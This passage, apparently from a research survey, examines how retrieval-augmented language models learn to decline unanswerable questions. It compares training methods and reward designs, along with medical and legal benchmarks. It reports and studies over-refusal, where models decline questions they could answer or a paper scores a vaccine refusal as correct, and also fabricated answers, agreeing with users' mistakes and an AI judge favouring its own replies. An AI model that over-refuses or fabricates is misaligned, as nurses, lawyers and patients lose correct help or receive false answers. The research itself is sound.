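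They then compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which includes passages in the training examples. One version used only irrelevant passages and trained the model to give the correct answer if it already knew it and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Another used only useful passages and trained the model to always give the correct answer. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's scores. Over-refusal here is the share of questions the model declined out of those it knew from memory.

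| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: correct / wrong / declined | Over-refusal with those passages | One useful passage and nine irrelevant: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 53 / 36 | 35.5% | 86 / 14 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8 / 20 / 72 | 67.8% | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 33 / 24 / 42 | 27.0% | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| In-context, useful passages | 40 / 60 / 0 | 0% | 83 / 17 / 0 |

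R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. In-context training with irrelevant passages reduced it and tripled the number of correct answers when all the passages were useless. But when a useful passage was present, the model trained this way gave 22 fewer correct answers per 100 than before training and only 1 fewer wrong answer. It often declined questions it couldn't answer from memory, even though the passage contained the answer. The paper's measure of overall accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 78.7%, which understates this loss because the measure counts many of those refusals as proper.

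The choice of method therefore depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose 800 of the pharmacy's 1,000 questions come with one useful passage and 200 with none. At these rates, the untrained model gives 712 correct answers and 216 wrong ones. R-Tuning gives 651 correct and 149 wrong, and in-context training with irrelevant passages gives 581 correct and 150 wrong. R-Tuning is the better of the two trained models here, despite its high over-refusal. It improves on the untrained model if *c* is above about 0.9, but it sends about 200 questions to the pharmacists, compared with the untrained model's 73.

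Better refusals did not always come with better calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. With ten irrelevant passages, R-Tuning raised overall accuracy from 29.0% to 45.7%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.325 to 0.408. A version trained on both useful and irrelevant passages had the best score, 0.189, but it never declined to answer. A model can decline the right questions and still be overconfident about the rest. Accuracy also depends on whether the model ignores bad passages and uses good ones, and the training changed both.

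To reduce over-refusal, Zhou and colleagues added a gate that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to determine whether to trust the model's memory. The system declines only when neither its memory nor the passages seem to support an answer. In a test with ten irrelevant passages, the model trained on irrelevant passages had an over-refusal rate of 17.6% with the gate, compared with 46.2% with a plain confidence threshold, and overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The recovered answers come from the model's memory, so a pharmacy would have to decide whether it wants them.

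### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), most leading search agents are trained with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of scoring on Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. The model declined 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14%, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading would predict.

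Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets *c* to 1. The training algorithm compares each response with the others in its group. If response *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The three-way reward gives the refusal an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead contains a refusal and a correct answer, the refusal gets the −1.

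They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with the three-way reward produces a model that gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than training with the right-or-wrong reward, so it is better if *c* is above about 0.27. The model is better than declining every question only if *c* is below 2.4.

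A hospital could make the model more cautious by rewarding refusals. In theory, a reward of 0.5 for declining teaches the model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which corresponds to a *c* of 3. A reward of 0.8 corresponds to a *c* of 9. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to 0.5 on their main test set, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct ones fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which again weights the two equally (*c* = 1). The reward of 0.5 is better once *c* is above about 1.7.

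The algorithm may not follow the theory closely, though. In a group that contains only refusals and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward, so declining is reinforced equally whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.9. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, early in training, such groups dominate what a model learns about declining. In some runs the model ended up declining every question. All its responses then scored the same, so it stopped learning, a failure they call the "abstention trap".

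Their remedy is to make the reward depend on whether the model can solve the question:

| Sampled responses to the question | Correct answer | Declining | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | – | +1 | −1 |

In the first stage of training, they also used a right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions, so that the model keeps trying to answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions and then tested it, without documents, on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The last two columns give figures per 100 questions, calculated from their results.

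| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | +12 | −339 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | +21 | −31 |
| Three-way reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | +35 | +3 |
| Adaptive reward | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | +48 | −28 |

Gao and colleagues' adaptive reward prevents most of the errors without losing correct answers, which is impressive on a subject the training did not cover. They treat the three-way reward's loss of correct answers as a fault, but that reward may suit drug doses better. The three-way model is better once *c* exceeds 3.4, and it is the only one here that beats declining everything at *c* = 9. That last result does not hold with Qwen 2.5 7B, where both methods scored well below zero at *c* = 9.

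The adaptive reward is also poorly suited to high-risk questions. If one in eight sampled responses is correct, declining scores no better than a wrong answer, so the training favours guessing even though the guess is usually wrong.

### Rewards that depend on the evidence

The rewards above depend on whether the answer is correct, but a specialist system's answers also need support from its documents. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead reward a model for judging whether its passages are sufficient. They take real search results and, for half of the training examples, replace the passages that contain the evidence with other passages. The model then has to recognise when passages are related to the question but don't answer it, as in the pharmacy example.

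It must either quote the evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{wrong format}\\0.5 & \text{right format, wrong judgement}\\1.5 & \text{correctly reports insufficient evidence}\\1.5+R_c & \text{correctly answers from the evidence}\end{cases}$$

where *R*꜀ measures how closely the quotation and the answer match the expected words. These numbers lean towards answering. If *R*꜀ is 1, the model earns more by answering whenever the chance that its evidence is sufficient is above one in three. A hospital would want a larger reward for reporting insufficient evidence.

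On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, the training made Qwen3-4B more cautious. The share of cases with insufficient evidence that it recognised rose from 42.2% to 74.9%, while its correct answers to questions with sufficient evidence fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, both figures improved by a few points. The same reward made Llama 3.1 8B less cautious on HotpotQA. Its correct answers rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, but the share of insufficient cases it recognised fell from 89.2% to 44.6%.

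The comparison also included models from other projects, some with extreme results. On QASPER, the 8-billion-parameter TrustAlign model recognised 97.6% of insufficient cases but correctly answered only 9.7% of the other questions. An ARENA model of the same size recognised 0.4% of insufficient cases and correctly answered 69.2% of the other questions.

Zhao and colleagues let the model guess from memory after it warns that the evidence is insufficient, and they count the reply as a success because it includes the warning. A pharmacy should block such guesses, because a nurse in a hurry might use a guessed dose and overlook the warning.

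### Answering, asking or declining

Sometimes a system should neither answer nor decline, but ask the user for another fact. In Baidya's example, a user who has worked for fourteen months asks about entitlement to redundancy pay, which the law grants after two years of service. A system that only states the two-year rule has quoted the law correctly but misled the user. It should have asked how long the user had worked there.

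PassiveQA chooses between answering, asking a clarifying question and declining. Baidya fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B as a planner that makes this choice from the question, related facts in a knowledge graph and a list of missing details. Separate components then write the response. The planner chose to decline 58.1% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 13.3% for Baidya's gate. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was much lower for asking (32.6%) than for declining (63.4%).

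It also chose correctly in only 25.6% of conversations, compared with 78.4% of single questions. Baidya attributes much of this to a 512-token input limit, which cut off earlier messages. A nurse's third message about the same patient could fail for the same reason.

There are reasons to doubt how much of the improvement came from the training. Baidya tested the gate and the planner on different sets of questions. The data preparation also used the correct action, so the list of missing details that the planner receives as input was always empty for questions labelled "answer". The test questions came from the same prepared data, so they may have contained hints that real questions would lack. The abstract also reports that the planner reduced the hallucination rate to 33.8%, but the paper's table gives that figure for the gate.

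Peng and colleagues greatly improved the handling of unanswerable requests on TriviaQA with a stricter prompt and no training. Baidya's conclusion that changes made without training cannot teach a system when to decline is therefore too strong.

### Gates and training compared

Sun and colleagues used their smallest model to compare their training with a gate that checked whether repeated answers agreed. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 45 correct answers and 45 wrong or unsupported ones with the gate, and 42 and 22 with the training. Training was clearly better in this test, although a gate based on sufficient context might have done better than one based on agreement.

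Letting the answering model decide for itself whether it has enough information to answer is less promising. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about *Minecraft* features newer than the documents. In one set-up, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more searches. Compared with a single search, this significantly reduced correct refusals in 30 of 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

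| | Gate outside the model | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The hospital can change a threshold in minutes and see which rule stopped a question | A change in caution usually needs more training |
| Cost | Labelled questions to set the threshold, and sometimes extra model calls for every question | Thousands of examples and access to the model's weights, but little extra cost per question |
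| New knowledge base | The threshold needs checking again | Results vary, and a failure may need retraining |
| Over-refusal | Adjustable, but a poor signal stops good answers too | Can spread to questions the model could answer |

Transfer to a new knowledge base is the least certain of these. Gao and colleagues' biomedical results are encouraging, but R-Tuning's refusal of school mathematics shows how badly trained refusals can spread. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained refusals often do not carry over to other subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken them. A hospital that fine-tunes its model on new protocols would therefore need to test the model's refusals again. Training a model to judge the passages it is given, as Zhao and colleagues do, seems more likely to transfer than training it on the limits of its memory, because the passages change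 with the knowledge base.

A hospital can combine training and thresholds by starting with a model trained to recognise insufficient evidence, then adding a threshold that it sets using its own questions. It could then make the assistant more cautious about doses than about opening hours, which a single trained level of caution would not allow.

### What a useful refusal contains

Sun and colleagues trained their models to give one fixed refusal: "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge and the references." This reply prevents a fabricated answer but doesn't tell the user what to do next. A more useful refusal would state what the system searched, what it could not find and who can help.

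For the meropenem question, the assistant could reply: "I searched the dosing protocols, the drug list and the product labels, and found no meropenem dose for adults on continuous dialysis. The doses I found are for other patients and may be unsafe here. Please call the on-call pharmacist." The program should fill in the list of sources from its search records. It could also pass the question and the search results to the pharmacist, so the nurse doesn't have to explain everything again.

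The wording "found no dose" matters because the documents may still contain one. If the assistant declined to answer all of the roughly 150 questions where retrieval missed the answer, along with the 200 whose answers are absent, a statement that the documents contain no answer would be false about 43% of the time. A nurse who believed it might not look in a protocol that has the dose.

A system that declines to answer should also not deny that something exists just because its documents don't mention it. One of Thakur and colleagues' questions is how much protection copper horse armour gives in *Minecraft*. The documents predate the item and list only other kinds of armour. One model correctly replied that the text did not contain the answer. Another said that the item was not recognised and so gave no protection, when it actually gives 4 points. An AI assistant in a pharmacy could make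 the same mistake and deny that a newly approved drug exists.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to explain its refusals. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. A second model checks the explanation against a reference. *Abstain-R1* reports large improvements over the original 3-billion-parameter model in both declining and explaining. However, the model loses 1 point for declining an answerable question and nothing for answering it wrongly. A hospital using such a model for drug doses would need to penalize wrong answers more than unnecessary refusals.

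An explanation can also show the hospital how to fill the gap. Baidya's system distinguishes between topics missing from the knowledge base and topics covered without the necessary detail. If the hospital has no protocol for a drug, the pharmacists may need to write one. If a protocol exists but omits patients on continuous dialysis, its author can add the dose for them.

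## Tests of whole systems in medicine

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of a system or asked general-knowledge questions. In medicine, where both fabricated answers and over-refusal can injure someone, researchers have also tested complete systems, sometimes with doctors as judges.

### How each error can injure a patient

A fabricated meropenem dose may be too low to stop the infection from spreading, or high enough to cause seizures. Declining to answer prevents the wrong dose but may delay the antibiotic, which can also be dangerous in a severe infection. The delay was avoidable if one of the hospital's protocols contained the dose.

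Over-refusal can be mistaken for good behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to choose "I don't know" instead of guessing. One of its examples is a question about the vaccine vial monitor, a heat-sensitive label. The options included the expected answer, that the outer circle is darker than the inner square, which means the vaccine is still usable. The trained model chose "I don't know", and the paper presents this as a correct refusal. A health worker who got that reply might throw away good vaccine or send a child home without it.

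The harm from a refusal depends on what the user does next. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared clinicians' and language models' answers to written cases from Kenya. Clinicians averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the models scored above 4.25, with higher scores meaning less potential harm. The cases were not real consultations, and the study did not test retrieval. Still, in a clinic with no specialist to call, declining may leave the patient with a worse answer than the model would have given. If that makes a refusal twice as bad as a correct answer is good, the reject rule's threshold at *c* = 9 falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

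### What retrieval adds to medical answers

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and compared four search methods and four document collections. Two collections were expert sources: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts of biomedical papers, and passages from 18 medical textbooks. The other two were Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a site where doctors reply to patients. The program put the top five documents into the prompt.

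The table shows average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

| Model | No search | With the best collection | With the worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Search lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. For questions that needed a written answer, the best collection raised the average word overlap with a reference answer by at most 1.2 points out of 100. Word overlap is a poor measure for a pharmacy, since an answer can match the reference in every word except the dose. The lay collections did about as well as the expert ones, and the choice of search method made little difference.

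Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect the main bottleneck is that the models use evidence poorly, though they say they did not measure this directly. Another possibility is that the models could already answer most of the test questions, so the documents added little.

A smaller test separates these explanations somewhat. It used 100 research questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe", for which every search method had found text that a language model judged adequate. The researchers then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. These are the results with BM25, the word-based search:

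| Model | No search | Adequate text | Adequate text and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The Llama models gained 17 and 25 points from adequate text, while the Qwen models gained nothing, so what limits accuracy depends on the model. With the unrelated documents, all five models scored lower than they did without search, and lower than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

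This is a reason to be cautious about retrieving more text when the answer is missing. If the pharmacy raised its limit from 5 passages to 25 to look for the meropenem dose, the 20 extra passages might not contain the dose either. The study did not score declining, so it does not show whether such passages would lead to more fabricated answers or more refusals.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with older models. Eighteen medical experts examined answers to 200 questions, half of them from real patients. Only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and all 16 together supported only 33% of the statements that a good answer had to contain. The study does not separate facts that the collections lacked from facts that the search missed. With retrieval, answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were up to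 6% less factual and 5% less complete. On a separate exam, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the search improved Llama's accuracy by 12% and GPT-4o's by 3.4%.

Retrieval helped much more in two German tests based on clinical guidelines. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, access to neurovascular guidelines raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%, and most of the remaining errors came from failed searches. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, access to a guideline on oral and facial surgery cut fabricated content from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Accuracy rose mainly in the weaker models.

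The contrast probably arises because a model is less likely to have memorised the details of a German guideline than the material in common medical exams, so the retrieved text can help it more. A model is also less likely to have memorised a hospital's own protocols. But both tests asked about the guidelines' contents, so they show how well retrieval works only when the sources contain the answer.

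In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding guideline excerpts slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B, a medical model. The models sometimes declined to answer because the excerpts lacked the information, even when the question was which cells HIV mainly infects, a textbook fact. At other times they pointed out the gap and answered from general knowledge. After the researchers removed the questions for which a model had stated that the information was missing, retrieval improved Llama's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones.

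Some of the apparent damage from retrieval therefore came from how the test scored refusals. Those refusals were errors only if the service allows answers from general knowledge.

### Matching a knowledge graph to the question

A hospital might try to fill gaps in its documents by merging them with a broader source. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested how a knowledge graph's scope affects accuracy in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*. They built one graph about type 2 diabetes, one about Alzheimer's disease and one from papers that discuss both, all using PubMed abstracts.

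One hundred multiple-choice questions came from the graph of papers on both diabetes and Alzheimer's. Another 110 came from facts that the separate graphs for each disease had in common, such as the role of inflammation. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Graph searched | Questions from the graph on both diseases | Questions from facts common to the two separate graphs |
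|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 52.9% |
| Diabetes | 80.1% | 50.6% |
| Alzheimer's | 83.1% | 55.7% |
| Diabetes and Alzheimer's together | 81.7% | 52.7% |
| Papers on both diseases | 82.1% | 48.0% |
| All three | 82.4% | 51.9% |

On the questions about common facts, the Alzheimer's graph raised accuracy by about 3 points, and adding the diabetes graph cancelled the gain. Anuyah and colleagues think this happened because a merged graph returns facts that are true of one disease but irrelevant to the question. They recommend choosing a graph that matches the question and adding others only with a filter that ranks off-topic facts lower.

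Their stronger claim, that matching the scope is decisive, has less support. The first set of questions came directly from the graph on both diseases, so its scope matched perfectly, yet searching it lowered accuracy by 4 points. The effect also varied greatly by model. On the first set, the Alzheimer's graph raised Mixtral 8x7B from 79% to 88% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 83% to 66%. The significance tests are also weak, because each result comes from only three runs, one at each of three randomness settings.

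Newer models have little to gain on the first set. Without a graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99% of the first set correctly but only 63% of the second.

For the pharmacy, the results favour searching the hospital's protocols first and turning to a broader source only if the protocols lack the answer. Merging the two could fill some gaps but cause errors on questions the assistant already answers correctly. *MED-COPILOT*'s guideline graph also had mixed effects, helping on one exam but not on another.

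### Carrying the quality of each fact into the answer

Even a graph with the right scope can contain wrong facts, because language models make mistakes when extracting them from text. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a quality score with each fact and uses it when the system answers. The paper applies the method to Chinese diabetes guidelines.

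The score combines a structural score *S* and an evidence score *E*, both between 0 and 1:

$$Q=0.3\,S+0.7\,E,\qquad E=0.3\,E_{\text{model}}+0.2\,E_{\text{freq}}+0.5\,E_{\text{human}}$$

*S* is high when the fact has a sensible form, with known terms in the right roles. *E*_model is the share of extraction models that found the fact, and *E*_freq rises with the number of passages that contain it. *E*_human is 1 if a person has accepted the fact and 0.5 if nobody has reviewed it.

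For example, suppose two of three models extract a well-formed fact from a single passage. *Q* is about 0.67 without a review and about 0.84 if a reviewer accepts the fact. Facts that score at least 0.85 form the core tier, those from 0.70 to 0.85 the extended tier, and the rest the exploratory tier. Acceptance therefore moves this fact from the exploratory tier to the extended tier.

For each question, the program ranks facts by quality (40%) and relevance (60%) and retrieves five passages from the guidelines. The prompt instructs the model to rely mainly on core facts and not to present exploratory ones as definite. For doses and contraindications, exploratory facts are for reference only. If neither the facts nor the passages give enough support, the model should state that limit.

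On 301 questions, the full system reduced the share of answers that omitted the required knowledge from 16.3% without retrieval to 5.3%, and the share that contradicted the guidelines from 16.3% to 2.7%. Much of this improvement came from retrieval itself. Retrieving facts and passages without the quality score reduced omissions to 8.3%, and ranking by quality reduced them to 5.0%. Adding the tier instructions lowered contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

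Two diabetes specialists, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated answers to 100 questions on a five-point scale. Overall quality averaged 4.21 without retrieval, 4.68 with the full system and 4.80 when the researchers supplied the required facts directly. These ratings matter because the automatic tests used GLM-4-Plus as the judge, and the same model had helped extract the facts and written the answers.

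The instruction to admit a lack of support is sensible, but the evaluation could not show whether the system declines when the graph lacks the answer. Hu and colleagues wrote the 301 questions from facts in the graph, so no required fact was missing from it. In 15 of the 16 remaining omissions, the search failed to retrieve the fact.

A quality score also does not measure whether a fact answers the question. The usual adult dose of meropenem could be a core fact and still be wrong for the nurse's patient.

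Extraction can create a similar problem by dropping a condition. Experts who checked facts from a newer edition of the guidelines found 859 errors, 57 of which were facts that hold only for certain patients but appeared in the graph without that restriction. For example, a dose for people with healthy kidneys could become a dose for everyone. The system links each fact to the passage it came from, so the pharmacy could display that passage beside the dose.

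### Examinations with the correct option removed

Medical exams do not test how a system handles a question its sources cannot answer. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored 95.6% to 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing examination. These scores show extensive medical knowledge, but the correct answer is always among the options, so a model can reach it by ruling out the others and never gains by declining.

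Some researchers therefore remove the correct option. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced it with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models were less accurate after the change. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and most for Llama 3.3 70B, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

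The wording of the new option also matters. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, with three different replacements. On complex real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about 50% of the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it chose a wrong answer. When the options included both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", the 17 models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the test, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%.

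Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as the gap between a model's accuracy when the answer is present and its rate of declining when the answer is absent. The gap generally widened with model size, because accuracy improved more than the rate of declining. However, most of the models they tested were small or old, and exam-style prompts push a model towards choosing a diagnosis.

Newer models did better on easier questions. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used 100 MedQA questions. One version replaced the right answer with a statement that no other option was correct. Another left out the patient's case and made "There is not enough information" the correct choice. The table shows how often each model still picked a definite answer.

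| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Definite answer with the correct option removed | Definite answer with the case removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 6% | 15% |

The most accurate models were not always the least likely to decline, but the differences are small for a test of this size. The prompt also included a warning that the answer might be missing, which a nurse asking a question would not give.

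Removing the case from a question does not always make it unanswerable. On MedMCQA, a set of shorter exam questions, the four models still gave a definite answer 86% to 92% of the time after the case was removed. Afrasyab attributes this to the test, because many of its questions make sense without a case. Counting such answers as fabrications would reward models for declining questions they could answer.

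### Leaving out half of the patient's message

Real users often leave out details without saying so. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, clinicians preferred answers generated with retrieval, but the benefit was smaller for vague complaints such as "unexplained fatigue". The study concludes that a real service would need ways to refuse, signal uncertainty and pass cases to a doctor.

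Afrasyab tested replies to such gaps by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench. A good reply would point out what was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The table shows the share of replies that instead gave a confident, definite answer.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Judges from the other three companies |
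|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged its own replies and third when models from other companies judged them. Part of that difference reflects general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also rated the other models more highly than any other judge did.

Clinicians were often stricter than the AI judges. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges rated 66% to 84% as suitably cautious. Two independent clinicians, who did not know which model had written each reply, accepted 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four AI judges had approved. The clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies, so their ratings did not give a single medical standard for the AI judges to match.

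The automatic deletion cut off 24 of the 33 different messages in the sample in the middle of a word, and left 14 that could still be answered. Afrasyab, a physician, therefore picked out the 28 replies where the clinical question really did lack important information. The two clinicians accepted 46% and 68% of these replies, so the faulty messages do not explain their strictness.

A hospital testing its own assistant should have pharmacists check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts before relying on it. GPT-5.5 rated 16% of the sampled replies too confident, whereas the stricter clinician rated 48% too confident. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would flag 32 replies to the pharmacy's 200 questions with no answer in the sources, and the clinician would flag 96. The hospital should also include complete, answerable questions, because an assistant that always asked for more information would get a perfect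 score on Afrasyab's test.

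## Audits and case records of legal and public-information products

Researchers could inspect most of the systems in the medical trials because they had built them. Lawyers and the public mostly use finished products, whose makers choose the documents, search method and model and publish little about them.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers told lawyers that retrieval had largely solved the problem of fabricated answers. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested those claims on three products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from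 Thomson Reuters, searches only about 90,000 guides, checklists and templates.

The researchers used 202 questions of four types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death claim against an airline after a crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of US states accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
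| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can face a theft charge for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

The researchers took 20 questions from bar exam practice papers and 20 from an existing test set, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made a product look bad.

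People with legal training graded every reply in two steps. They judged whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal, counting a partly correct reply as correct if it contained nothing false, and then checked the citations in correct replies. A reply was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It was incomplete if the product refused to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. It was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. A separate grader scored 48 of the replies and agreed with the original result 85.4% of the time.

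The last three columns of this table are calculated from the published rates, counting every incomplete reply as declined. As before, *c* is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Fabricated | Selective accuracy | Score per 100 at c = 1 | Better than declining everything if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 79% | +48 | 3.8 |
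| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 56% | +9 | 1.3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 54% | +3 | 1.2 |

(One passage of the paper gives 41% and 19% as the accuracy of the two Thomson Reuters products.)

The products do not lie along one curve on a plot of risk against coverage. Ask Practical Law AI declined most often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than Westlaw's. Per 100 questions, it fabricated as many answers as Lexis+ AI and gave 45 fewer accurate ones, so Lexis+ AI is better whatever the value of *c*. Westlaw gave 22 more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI and 16 more fabricated ones, so Westlaw is the better of the two only if *c* is below about 1.4.

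Ask Practical Law AI had low coverage because its guides lack the answers to many questions about case law. The audit therefore partly tested how the product responds when its sources lack the answer. It declined most of the questions it could not handle, but nearly half of the answers it did give were fabricated.

All the products did best on the questions with false premises. This is encouraging, but there were only 22 such questions and the grading was lenient. A refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct on these questions only, and Ask Practical Law AI refused nearly all of them.

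### Where the errors came from

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw could in principle reach every document the questions required, so their errors were mostly retrieval misses or misreadings. Because each product lists the documents it retrieved, Magesh and colleagues could compare the list with the reply and suggest one or more likely causes for an error.

| Contributing cause, as a share of fabricated replies | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
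|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better searching would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Its reply about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them. One of its replies stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, and another described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible.

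When asked about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case as one of the judge's notable opinions. A different judge had written it, but the plaintiff's surname was Luther, which probably brought the case to the top of the search. The citation was real and the link worked, so a lawyer would have had to open the case to find the mistake. The nurse who asks about meropenem is at risk from the same kind of near miss.

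Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product writes the text first and then adds citations, leaving out any case that its database flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard made checking harder by removing the reader's best clue that the statement was false.

Westlaw's longer answers probably also raised its error rate. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough for an answer to count as fabricated. If every word carried the same risk of error as in Lexis+ AI's answers, lengthening those answers to 350 words would raise the share with an error from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's actual share was 44%, so on that rough assumption length explains less than half of the gap between the two products.

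### What the vendors objected to

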